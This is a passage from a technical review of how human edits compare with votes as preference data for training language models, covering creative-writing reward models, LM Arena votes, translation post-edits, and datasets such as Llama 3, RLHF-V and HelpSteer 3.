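No system in the benchmark reached 60% on LM Arena, and Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that crowd votes may be noisier than experts' judgments. Noise would lower every system's score, but it can't explain a fall from 72.6% to 51.0%.

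Suppose each voter picks the more popular response with probability $q$. Even a perfect predictor of popularity would match a share $q$ of the votes. OpenAI's o3 matched 59.6%, so $q$ must be about 0.6 or more. If the reward model could identify the more popular response 72.6% of the time, as it could on LAMP, it would match

$$0.726 \times 0.6 + 0.274 \times 0.4 \approx 0.545$$

of the votes even at that low value of $q$. Its interval on LM Arena ends at 53.2%. The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, but it suggests that the model misses whatever makes a response popular with the crowd.

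*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that LM Arena votes are predictable. A reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on some of the site's votes, reached an AUC of 0.716 on others. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of "A wins" to a pair that A won than to a pair that A lost, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The site's voters are clearly not choosing at random, but these votes covered many kinds of subjective request, and votes on creative writing could be harder to predict.

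### Experts and ordinary readers

A difference in taste fits the results better. Nine of the ten models trained on LAMP scored above 70% on LAMP itself but averaged 49.8% on LM Arena. The tenth, a version of Llama that used only scores, got 40.3% on LAMP. GPT-4o with a few examples in its prompt also got 40.3%, and the other untrained language models scored between 37% and 42%. Those six systems averaged 56.4% on LM Arena. A score of 40% on LAMP means that a system usually chose the version the writers liked less, so the systems that disagreed with the writers predicted the crowd's votes better on average.

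Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared the two kinds of reader. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing programs, to imitate well-known authors, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. The writers then judged each other's work against the AI versions. A group of 131 college-educated people from Britain and the United States judged the same texts. None of the judges knew which texts were AI-generated.

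The writers preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges consistently preferred the AI version. To explain their choices, the lay judges praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and the writers discussed narrative voice, the inner life of characters, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning. An editor with the writers' tastes might well cut something a lay reader enjoyed.

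Marco and colleagues looked for the same divide across five earlier data sets, with 101 readers and 1,471 stories. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict from 17 measurable features which story the reader preferred, then grouped readers by the features that mattered most. One group was mainly lay readers, and its choices depended more on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The other was mainly experts, and its choices depended more on variety of theme, rhythm and shifts in emotion. But the lay readers and the experts had mostly read different stories, so some of the grouping may reflect the stories. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's comparison is stronger because both groups judged the same pairs.

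Because of these differences in taste, a developer using Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's retrained reward model could reject the writing that most customers would choose. The researchers had added more human writing to the model's training data and used it to compare writers given detailed instructions. Creative writing students' imitations got a median score of 8.6, while the latest models of early 2025 got about 7.0. This gap is partly a result of the training, because the researchers assigned a score of 10 to every training passage by an award-winning author and 7.5 to every published passage by a student. The lay judges preferred AI to human imitations in a very similar task, though the AI models were older.

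Experts' votes can change too. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o on the complete works of the writers it was imitating, expert judges preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The LAMP edits correct the habits of 2024 models, such as clichés and needless explanation. A reward model trained to penalise those habits may be much less useful for comparing models that no longer have them.

### What the crowd's votes record

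LM Arena voters also respond to differences that never appear in the LAMP edits. Movva and colleagues developed a way to find such differences without deciding in advance what to look for. They convert both responses in a pair to lists of numbers that capture their meaning and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each pair's difference using about four of 32 features. A language model names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how that feature affects a response's chance of winning after adjusting for length.

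On LM Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowered it by 31 points, and cautious or noncommittal wording lowered it by 21. A model can learn little about any of these from the LAMP edit pairs, because both texts in each pair are prose paragraphs that attempt the task. Movva and colleagues call the differences that occur within a data set's pairs its measurable preferences. If neither text in any pair has a heading, we can't tell from the data whether people like headings.

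By a rough calculation, always choosing the more heavily formatted response, and guessing when the two didn't differ in formatting, would match about 54% of votes, more than the best edit-trained model matched. The responses differed in formatting in 45% of pairs, and an effect of 19 points means that the more heavily formatted one won about 59.5% of those. The comparison with the model isn't exact, because the formatting figures cover all kinds of subjective request. Formatting probably matters less in fiction, and the 100-word minimum would have removed many refusals from the benchmark.

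Edits from a deployed assistant could cover some of this. Users can delete headings or turn a list into a paragraph, and a log would record these changes. Refusals would remain a problem, because a user who gets one has nothing useful to edit and will probably rephrase the request or leave.

Votes from one source don't always predict votes from another either. Movva and colleagues compared several vote data sets and found that some preferences reversed between them. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on LM Arena and on Reddit, where upvotes serve as votes, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic. LM Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which was the most disliked of the tested features in PRISM, a data set whose creators encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects. A reward model trained on LM Arena votes could therefore do badly on PRISM, but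 that wouldn't show that votes can't be used as preference data. To judge fairly a model that was trained on edits and fails to predict votes, researchers need to know how well votes transfer between the same two groups of people and kinds of request.

A developer may not want to predict every vote. Many of the LM Arena votes against refusals favored a response with toxic or sexual content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. The same correction changed the ratings of 16 of 30 language models by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

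Averages over voters can also hide individual tastes. In Community Alignment, a data set that identifies its annotators, people generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's preference between the two from up to 16 of their conversations raised the AUC for predicting their other votes by up to 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but it suggests that a person's past choices contain information that other people's votes don't.

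### Predicting the same person's vote

Chang and colleagues tried to predict people's votes from their mouse and eye movements instead of their edits. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose topics and questioned two language models side by side. The researchers recorded each worker's mouse position and used a webcam to track where they looked. After each pair of responses, the worker voted for one.

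The text alone predicted these votes poorly. Three reward models given only the question and the responses were right about 55% of the time on 695 comparisons, regardless of model size. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% using features such as how long the person spent on each response and how far they read. Mouse data mattered more than gaze data, especially for long responses, because people had to scroll to read them.

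The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Without that selection, the random forest scored 60.7%, which beats the text-based models by about five points instead of nine.

This result is not directly comparable with the LM Arena result. Chang and colleagues' model learned from these workers' votes and predicted each person's vote on a pair from their behavior on that same pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues used editors' changes to predict other people's votes on texts the editors had never seen. The higher accuracy shows that behavior can reveal something about a person's preference that isn't visible in the text. An edit might also reveal this, since it reflects what the user needed, but neither study compared people's edits with their own votes.

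The behavioral model also can't score a new response until someone has read it, because its input includes the reader's mouse movements. A reward model trained on edits takes only the text as input, so a developer can use it to choose among thousands of unseen drafts. To avoid needing a reader for each new response, Chang and colleagues used their model's predictions as labels for DPO. They trained eight small language models, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' responses from 1 to 10 before and after training. Labels based on mouse data without gaze raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for labels from a text-based reward model and 0.11 for the users' actual votes.

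The researchers trained on the predicted labels with a version of DPO that accounts for each label's confidence, but they used ordinary DPO for votes, which came without a confidence level. The results therefore don't show that behavior is better training data than votes. It is fairer to compare the mouse-based labels with the text-based ones, because both used the same method. Predicting votes more accurately also did not guarantee better training. Adding gaze data made the random forest more accurate, but the language models trained on its labels improved by only 0.19.

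## Training translation models on post-edits

Translation agencies produce edit pairs in their ordinary work. A system translates a document, a professional translator corrects the translation, and the client publishes the corrected version, called the post-edit. The work yields many edits, and the translator has a practical reason to make each one. Companies have usually discarded the machine's draft after publication, but anyone who keeps it has a source text, a draft and an edited version for every segment (usually a sentence).

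Other professionals generally find post-edits better than the drafts. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had 15 translators post-edit 99 English–Czech segments from a range of systems. Seventeen reviewers then corrected the results and marked errors, scoring each from 0 to 3 for severity. The reviewers knew that some texts might be raw machine output, but not which ones. For one system, the average severity per segment was 0.83 without post-editing and 0.28 with it. The second figure was the lowest in the study, so it may partly reflect chance, but the average across all the sources was still only 0.51.

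How much people edited also depended on what they were asked to do. The post-editors' versions of this system's output scored 0.80 for similarity to the draft, where 1 means no change. Reviewers of the same output, who were told to fix only true errors, produced versions that scored 0.92. The amount of editing in a translation log therefore partly reflects what the client asked for.

### Preferences by construction

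Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that a post-edit is a reliable preference "by construction". A voter has to work out which of two translations is better, whereas a post-editor starts with one translation and writes another to improve on it, so the preference exists before the second text does. They proposed using post-edits to get around the low reliability that Kreutzer and colleagues had found in votes on translations.

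The argument shows what the editor intended, but an editor can make a mistake or have unusual taste. In the English–German data that Berger and colleagues used, raters did score the post-edits higher than the drafts on average. In the 2020 competition that produced those data, Chatterjee and colleagues had 25 professional linguists rate translations from 0 to 100, and the post-edits averaged 83.5, compared with 71.5 for the drafts.

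Translators had left only 448 (6.4%) of the 7,000 Wikipedia sentences in the German training data unedited. In the Russian data, which came from Microsoft Office, 5,263 of the 9,290 segments (56.7%) were unedited. Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues (2019) explain in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* that the Office material consists mainly of short items such as menu commands, which a good system often gets exactly right.

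### Five ways to train on the same edits

Berger and colleagues started from Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, and used a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization (IPO). Because the edited text always wins its pair, DPO can keep pushing the two texts apart. IPO instead sets a target for the gap, by minimising

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

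where $y'$ is the post-edit and $y$ is the draft. Empty edits give no training signal here either, so IPO on its own learned from only 4,027 of the 9,290 Russian segments, while SFT could use them all.

In practice the target hardly mattered. Berger and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the target 5, but they ended each run when an automatic quality score stopped improving. By then the average gap on the German test pairs had widened by only about 0.1 per token.

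They compared SFT, IPO, and IPO with the SFT loss added. They also tried SFT first, followed by either of the other two. Quality in the table is the 0-to-100 score from XCOMET-XXL, a model trained to predict human judgments of translations. The last two columns show how often the model gave the post-edit a higher average probability per token than the draft, leaving out empty edits.

| Text or training method | Quality, German | Quality, Russian | Favors post-edit, German | Favors post-edit, Russian |
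|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 94.5 | 91.4 | – | – |
| Translators' post-edits | 97.0 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Tower-Base, untrained | 94.8 | 65.1 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Combined | 97.5 | 93.7 | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| SFT, then combined | 97.6 | 94.8 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

SFT alone brought the model roughly to the level of the post-edits. Preference training after SFT added another half point in German and about a point in Russian. IPO without SFT did badly in Russian because Tower-Base often translated its instructions instead of the source text, and learning to prefer one Russian sentence to another didn't correct that.

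SFT trained the model only on the post-edits, but it also made the drafts more probable because the two texts share most of their words. This side effect explains why adding preference training as a second step helped. In Russian, SFT raised the probability of the drafts more than that of the post-edits, and the model favored the post-edit slightly less often than before. In German, IPO alone made both texts less probable. SFT followed by preference training made the German post-edits more probable while keeping the probability of the drafts near or below where it started.

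The best German model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the original draft in about 70% of test pairs, up from 58%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The draft was still more probable in the other 30%. The model did no better on the pairs it had trained on (67.5%), so it had learned something general about what translators change rather than just memorising their corrections.

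Some of the trained models scored higher than the human post-edits, but this doesn't show that they translate better than the translators. Berger and colleagues used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, so they selected the models partly for high scores on that family of metrics. SFT followed by preference training also scored better than SFT alone on MetricX, a separate metric from Google, which makes the gain more believable, but no people were asked to judge the output.

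The study also has no model trained on votes. It shows that edit pairs contain information that SFT does not use, so a developer who already has post-edits should probably keep the drafts too. To find out whether edits can replace votes, researchers would need to collect linguists' votes on pairs of translations of the same 7,000 sentences, train a second model on those votes in the same way, and have other people compare the two models.

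### Two later uses of post-edits

A later paper suggests that most of the improvement comes from imitating the edits when the editors have knowledge the model lacks. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) studied technical terms at the software company SAP, whose dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", depending on whether the thing transferred is data, goods or a phone call. They collected 123,518 English–German examples in which a translator had replaced one listed translation of a term with another. The drafts the translators edited came from several systems over several years.

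Before training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-Base chose the translator's term 36.1% of the time. SFT on the post-edits raised this to 53.7%. Further training that combined SFT with preference losses, with extra emphasis on the words in each term, raised it to 56.3%. Further SFT with the same emphasis but no preference loss reached 55.8%, so the preferences added perhaps half a percentage point.

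After the first round of SFT, the model chose a dictionary translation 94.4% of the time, so most of its misses were terms that would be right in another context. It repeated the draft's rejected term 34.4% of the time. The researchers note that translators differ in their choice of terms, so some of these misses may be terms another translator would have left alone. Scoring against one editor's choices counts all of them as errors, whereas voters might be split or not care.

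In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used translation preference data that included both post-edits of output from an earlier model, Tower v2, and linguists' direct choices between translations. Preference training improved translation, but the researchers tested that stage only as a whole, and it also included a large amount of data labeled by automatic metrics and reward models. We can't tell whether the edits or the votes helped more, or whether either was necessary.

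### Edits stay close to the draft

A translator who corrects a draft usually keeps whatever is acceptable, including wording they would not have chosen. In the 2019 competition, English–German drafts needed about 0.17 edits per word to match their post-edited versions, but 0.42 to match translations that people had written independently. The post-editors therefore saw no need to fix many of the ways the drafts differed from independent translations.

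This is a form of anchoring, and it affects any comparison of systems that uses post-edits. If translators correct system A's drafts, the finished texts will resemble A's style, and A will appear to need less editing than an equally good system B. The bias is hard to remove even when translators can see several drafts. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) describes a project in which two French speakers saw nine machine translations of each English segment, picked one and edited it, sometimes borrowing from the others. DeepSeek-R1's translations needed an average of 0.12 edits per word to match the final text, while the averages for the other eight systems ranged from 0.26 to 0.33.

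DeepSeek-R1 may well have been the best of the nine, but Marmonier and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors whichever translation the editor started from, so its lead could come from both quality and anchoring. An editor might also reasonably start from the translation that looks quickest to fix rather than the one they would vote for as best. Blind votes on the nine translations, from people who had not seen the final text, would help separate these effects.

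### Stale preferences

Anchoring becomes a bigger problem when a company replaces its translation system. Its existing post-edits are corrections of the old system's drafts, and a company that translates millions of segments a month can't afford to collect new ones for every upgrade. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's translation services, calls this the stale preference problem.

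They measured the anchoring on 24,220 English–Hindi segments. The post-edits differed from the old system's output by an average of 0.426 edits per word, and from the output of a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, by 0.517. Of the post-edits, 55.3% were closer to the old output, 23.7% to the new, and the rest were equally far from both. This is strong evidence that the post-edits were closer to the old output, but weaker evidence that anchoring was the cause, because the old system might have been closer to the translators' usual style anyway. An independent human translation of each segment would have provided a baseline, as it did in the 2019 competition.

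Their definition of staleness compares the post-edit $y'$ with $y_b$, the translation that the new model writes for the same source. Suppose $Q_k$ measures quality on dimension $k$, such as style or accuracy. The preference data are stale for the new model if, in a non-negligible share of examples, there is a small set $S$ of dimensions for which

$$Q_k(y') > Q_k(y_b) \text{ if } k \in S, \qquad Q_k(y') < Q_k(y_b) \text{ if } k \notin S$$

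A stale post-edit is better in a few respects and worse in all the others. The definition doesn't involve the old draft $y$, so a post-edit can improve on its draft in every respect and still be stale.

Dhaipule and colleagues don't report how often their own data met this definition, because they didn't score the post-edits against the new model's translations. The evidence is indirect and comes from training the new model to imitate the post-edits. Its output then got worse on four of their seven quality checks and better on the other three, including accuracy. The post-edits were evidently poor examples in some respects, but this doesn't show that they were worse than the new model's own translations in most respects.

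### Learning from edits without copying them

StalePO, their training method, tries to learn from the difference between a draft and its post-edit without making the model write like either. It adjusts the DPO objective in three ways. Its loss for one example is

$$\sigma\big(\tilde r(y')\big) - \sigma\big(\tilde r(y') - \tilde r(y)\big) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

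where $\tilde r$ measures how much more probable a text has become since training began, with an adjustment described below.

The first two terms lower the probability of both the post-edit and the old draft, but they lower the draft's more. If $\tilde r$ is 0 for the post-edit and −1 for the draft, these terms add up to $0.50 - 0.73 = -0.23$. If both values fall by 1, to −1 and −2, the sum drops to $0.27 - 0.73 = -0.46$, and lower is better. DPO's loss would be the same in both cases, because the gap between the two values is 1 in both. It would also be the same if the gap opened because an inferior post-edit had become more probable.

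The last term anchors the new model to its own translation. It is zero as long as that translation is at least as probable as before training, and rises to $\lambda \log 2$, or about $0.69\lambda$, if the probability halves. Without this term, a model that learns only what to avoid could end up writing something worse than any of the three texts.

The third change, the adjustment inside $\tilde r$, penalises large changes in the model's next-token predictions from those it made before training. It measures these changes with KL divergence at each position in the post-edit and the draft. The probability of a whole sentence can stay about the same while the predictions within it change a lot. Checking each position limits such changes and makes the model less likely to overuse a few words.

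Dhaipule and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 new English–Hindi segments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each translation passed seven checks, including accuracy, fluency and adherence to the company's style guide. The table shows changes from the untrained model in percentage points. The last column gives the share of segments that passed all seven checks.

| Training method | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
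|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Downward push only | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Anchor only | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Token-level penalty only | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Downward push and anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
| StalePO, judged by professional translators | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

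DPO produced no improvement here, and none of the three changes helped much on its own. The downward push and the anchor together accounted for about half of StalePO's gain. The professional translators, who checked 2,000 segments, found almost the same overall improvement as Claude but a much larger gain in fluency than Claude did.

Accuracy fell according to both judgments. The professionals traced most of the loss to minor passages left untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. The style guide asks for everyday Hindi, which often uses English words where formal Hindi has its own. The model probably overapplied this style and kept English words that it should have translated.

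These gains also depended on choosing the right edits. For Hindi, the researchers used another language model to select post-edits that made the wording more conversational or fixed punctuation, because the new model was weak on style. They had to know the new model's faults to make that choice, and a log of edits to the old system can't provide that information. On English–Turkish, where they used every post-edit, StalePO raised the pass rate by 4.6 points and DPO lowered it by 0.2. No people checked the Turkish results. Amazon doesn't disclose the pass rates themselves, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement there was.

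A developer who judged these models by their closeness to the post-edits would not have chosen StalePO, even though it improved quality the most. StalePO lowered the BLEU score against the post-edits from the untrained model's 37.4 to 36.4, while SFT raised it to 45.8. Closeness to the post-edits therefore fails the decision test here, although it was compared with a set of quality checks rather than votes.

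SFT's success in the 2024 study is compatible with its near-failure at Amazon. In German, Tower-Base's own translations scored 94.8 and the post-edits 97.0, so the model had better translations to copy. Amazon's new model was already better than many of the edits in at least some respects. Dhaipule and colleagues recommend imitation when the post-edits are better throughout, and say that StalePO offers no benefit when the post-edits are worse throughout.

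### Better than the draft, worse than a third translation

Suppose an app tells its users "Enter your password", and three Hindi translations exist:

| Source | Translation | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | अपना पासवर्ड प्रवेश करें | Wrong: the verb means to go into a place |
| Post-edit | अपना पासवर्ड दर्ज करें | Correct but formal |
| New model | अपना पासवर्ड एंटर करें | Correct and conversational, as the style guide asks |

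The wrong verb in this example is invented, but the other two words for "enter" come from Dhaipule and colleagues, who found that StalePO preferred the third word where the post-edits had the second. The translator who corrected the old system's draft replaced only one word. That made the sentence correct, and the translator may not have thought it worth making more conversational.

If voters value the old draft at 0, the post-edit at 1 and the new model's translation at 2, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the post-edit will beat the old draft in 73% of votes and lose to the new translation in 73%. The translator might also prefer the new translation, which they never saw. Their edit showed a sound preference for the post-edit over the old draft, but that comparison no longer matters because the new model doesn't make the old mistake. SFT on the post-edit would teach the new model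 to write the version that most voters like less, and DPO might do the same.

The theory of coactive learning assumes only that an edit achieves part of the possible improvement, so a different text can achieve more. In the 2020 competition, the best automatic corrections did about as well as the post-edits in German but not in Chinese.

Before training, a company can check whether its old post-edits are still better than the new model's translations by having translators vote blind between the two for the same segments. A thousand votes would estimate the post-edits' win rate to within about three percentage points. If the post-edits win easily, SFT on them is a reasonable choice. If they lose, the company can ask the voters why and keep only the edits that correct a fault the new model still has. The company would need new votes after each upgrade, but a vote takes far less work than a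 new post-edit.

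## Training assistants on edits and votes together

Developers of general assistants also collect edits, sometimes from the same annotators who vote. A developer has to train the same model with and without the edits to find out what they add, and on edits alone and votes alone to find out whether edits could replace votes.

### Edited, chosen, rejected

For Llama 3, a family of language models that Meta released in 2024, annotators held conversations in which two different models answered each turn. They chose the better response and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "marginally" to "significantly". Meta then encouraged them to improve the response they had chosen. Some requests therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

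The edit adds to the vote that even the winner could have been better. If $r_e$, $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the three responses, a reward model can learn from up to three comparisons at once:

$$-\log\sigma(r_e - r_c) - \log\sigma(r_c - r_r) - \log\sigma(r_e - r_r)$$

Nobody compared the edited response with the rejected one, so the last term depends on the assumption that if the edit improved on the winner, it also beats the loser. An edit that made the response worse would mislabel the first comparison and perhaps the last.

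To save computation, Meta gave the reward model each request once, followed by all the responses to it in random order. This format sped up training without reducing accuracy, but the result doesn't show whether the edits helped, and Meta has published no comparison that leaves out the edited responses.

Some "edited" responses contain no human writing. Annotators could change the text themselves, or they could tell the model what was wrong and have it revise its own answer. The second method has the advantage that a reward model can't identify the preferred response by detecting human prose.

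Meta also used its preference data for DPO, keeping only the pairs in which annotators had rated the winner "better" or "significantly better". Those ratings compare the chosen response with the rejected one, and Meta has not said which pairs with an edited response it used. Two of its changes to DPO are still relevant to edits. First, Meta removed formatting tokens from the loss because the model sometimes repeated itself or stopped abruptly. It suspected that the loss was training the model to both produce and avoid tokens found in both winner and loser. Edit pairs share many words, so they could make this conflict worse. Second, Meta added an SFT term on the winner, with a weight of 0.2, to keep the winner's probability from falling. Similar combinations worked well on edited summaries and translations.

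For questions about images, annotators could correct factual errors in the response they had chosen. Meta made this optional because editing every response would have meant collecting fewer responses. It also created pairs by having a language model insert subtle errors into good answers, then treating the altered version as the rejected answer. Human evaluators consistently preferred the image model after DPO to the model before it, but the training data mixed votes, corrections and these artificial errors, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

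### Correcting false statements about images

An earlier project on hallucinations, *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), replaced votes entirely with edits. Hallucinations here are statements about an image that the image does not support. The project asked annotators to correct the false parts of a model's answers about images and leave the rest alone. It collected about 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

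Yu and colleagues argue against votes because two long descriptions differ in many ways at once. One may invent a chair and the other miscount the people, so annotators disagree about which is better. Even a clear vote doesn't show which of a hundred words decided it. A correction replaces only the false words with correct ones. They also say that corrections exclude superficial patterns a model might exploit, but this seems too strong, since annotators wrote all the corrected phrases.

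Ordinary DPO scores a response by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, each with the same weight. Yu and colleagues gave corrected tokens more weight:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y_u| + \gamma |y_c|}\left[\sum_{i \in y_u} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in y_c} \log p_i\right]$$

Here $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ contains the corrected ones, and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. $\gamma$ is set to 5, so if 6 of 60 tokens are corrections, they carry 36% of the total weight instead of 10%. Dividing by the total weight keeps longer responses from gaining an advantage.

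The result that drew attention was a comparison with LLaVA-RLHF, a model from the same period whose developers had used 10,000 votes. On 146 test questions, human checkers found hallucinations in 55.5% of RLHF-V's answers and 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's. But the two models differed in much more than their human feedback:

| | RLHF-V | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 1,400 corrected answers | 10,000 votes |
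| Language model inside | Vicuna 1.0, 13 billion parameters | Vicuna 1.5, 13 billion parameters |
| Training method | Weighted DPO | Separate reward model, then reinforcement learning on 72,000 examples |
| Other measures | Fine-tuning on human answers to questions about images; no image cropping | Extra text descriptions for the reward model |

The requests and the sampled answers also differed. Cropping can cut an object out of the image while the training text still mentions it, which teaches the model to describe objects that aren't in the image.

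Yu and colleagues tested how much some of these other measures contributed. The table below gives the percentage of answers with each kind of hallucination. Muffin is the model they started from, and VQAv2 is the set of human answers in the table above.

| Version | Any | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2, no corrections | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
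| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Corrections with weighted DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Half of the overall improvement came from training on VQAv2, before the model had seen any corrections. The corrections appear to account for all of the improvement on objects, which were the most common kind of error in the corrected answers. There is little evidence that extra weight on corrected tokens helps, since the difference of two percentage points is only about three of 146 answers.

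In a fairer test, Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with the 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF votes that concerned hallucination. The model trained on corrections improved faster, and 200 corrected answers reduced hallucinations about as much as the votes did. This is the closest to a matched comparison in any of these projects. However, the corrections were to Muffin's own answers, while other researchers had collected the votes for a different model. The corrections may have helped more partly because they addressed mistakes that Muffin made. Comparing the two by number of examples also favors corrections, because finding and fixing two or three errors takes longer than choosing between two answers.

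The corrections did not improve scores on a test of complex reasoning about images. With GPT-4 as the judge, Muffin scored 97.7, RLHF-V 91.6 and LLaVA-RLHF 111.4. Correcting only false statements doesn't reward a model for being more thorough, but votes on whole answers can.

Newer training methods still have the problem that the weighting was meant to solve. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) points out that methods like GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, typically give one reward to a whole response, even when only a small part of it is false. Corrections mark the false part, so they may still help with this problem even if votes remain the better guide to overall quality.

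### When editors follow someone else's opinion

In 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA released *HelpSteer 3*, a dataset with votes and edits on overlapping material. The requests came from conversations that people had shared with researchers or online, and two models from a set of 17 answered each one. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale and gave a short reason. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The dataset card lists 40,476 of these pairs and 14,461 edited responses.

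To collect edits, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, first had annotators comment in 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful each response was. Editors from a separate group then revised the response to address up to three of these comments. The researchers skipped responses that most annotators had called perfect, and those they had called not helpful, which would have needed a complete rewrite.

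Some editors ignored the comments and fixed what they thought was wrong. The researchers labeled these "bad edits" and had the work redone, and the data include both versions for 3,274 responses. The project thus treated editors' own opinions as mistakes, although an edit that replaces a vote is supposed to reveal the editor's opinion.

Wang and colleagues did this because, when they inspected disagreements, they found the commenters right much more often than the editors. They suggest that editors avoided noticing faults that would take a long time to fix, whereas commenters had no such incentive. Bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened it by 33, as one would expect if cutting is easier than adding. This is some of the best evidence from people that effort distorts edits, though the distortion may be smaller when people edit for themselves.

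The comments could be wrong too. One request in the collection was for a JavaScript program that scrambles the words of a sentence, with a maximum of 20 words. An annotator complained that the first response did not reverse the words or enforce the limit, although its code does both. An editor who followed that comment would have added features the program already had. Voters preferred the first response to the alternative by a clear margin.

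The two sets share items because the votes reuse requests and responses from the set of comments, and the edits start from responses in that same set. The JavaScript task, for example, has both votes and comments. However, voters compared responses from two models, so their votes don't show whether people preferred the edited version to the original.

NVIDIA also used the two sets for different purposes. It trained reward models on the votes, and the best scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a benchmark for such models. It used the edits to train a model to revise other models' responses after reading comments on them. With supervised fine-tuning alone, this model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, probably because human editors keep most of the original words, so a model that copies everything still predicts most of the target correctly. NVIDIA solved the problem by training a reward model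 to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies, then applying reinforcement learning.

Adding comments and revisions raised one 70-billion-parameter model's score from 85.0 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. In a separate comparison without reinforcement learning, a revising model that used comments scored 86.4, and one that had never seen any scored 84.5. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the model with comments scored lower, 64.4 against 67.4. Knowing the reason for an edit, which an ordinary edit log doesn't include, may therefore help mainly when the request is hard. However, Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the difference on that benchmark could be chance.

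### Describing a user's taste in words

A single user's edits can also help an assistant adapt to that user without any retraining. Gao and colleagues call their framework for this PRELUDE, and CIPHER is their method within it. The assistant's language model stays fixed, and only a growing list of written preferences changes. For each new request, CIPHER does the following:

1. It converts the context, such as an article to summarise, into a list of numbers and finds the most similar past contexts, usually five.
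2. It retrieves the preference stored with each of these, such as "bullet points, brief", and has the language model merge them into one description.
3. It adds this description to the prompt, and the language model writes a draft.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER measures the edit distance.
5. If the distance is above a set threshold, the language model writes a new description that explains the edit. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used. It stores the result with the context.

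Retrieval lets an assistant account for one person's different tastes in different tasks, and the user can read and correct the descriptions of those tastes. Fine-tuning a model for every user would be expensive and could undo safety work done on the original model.

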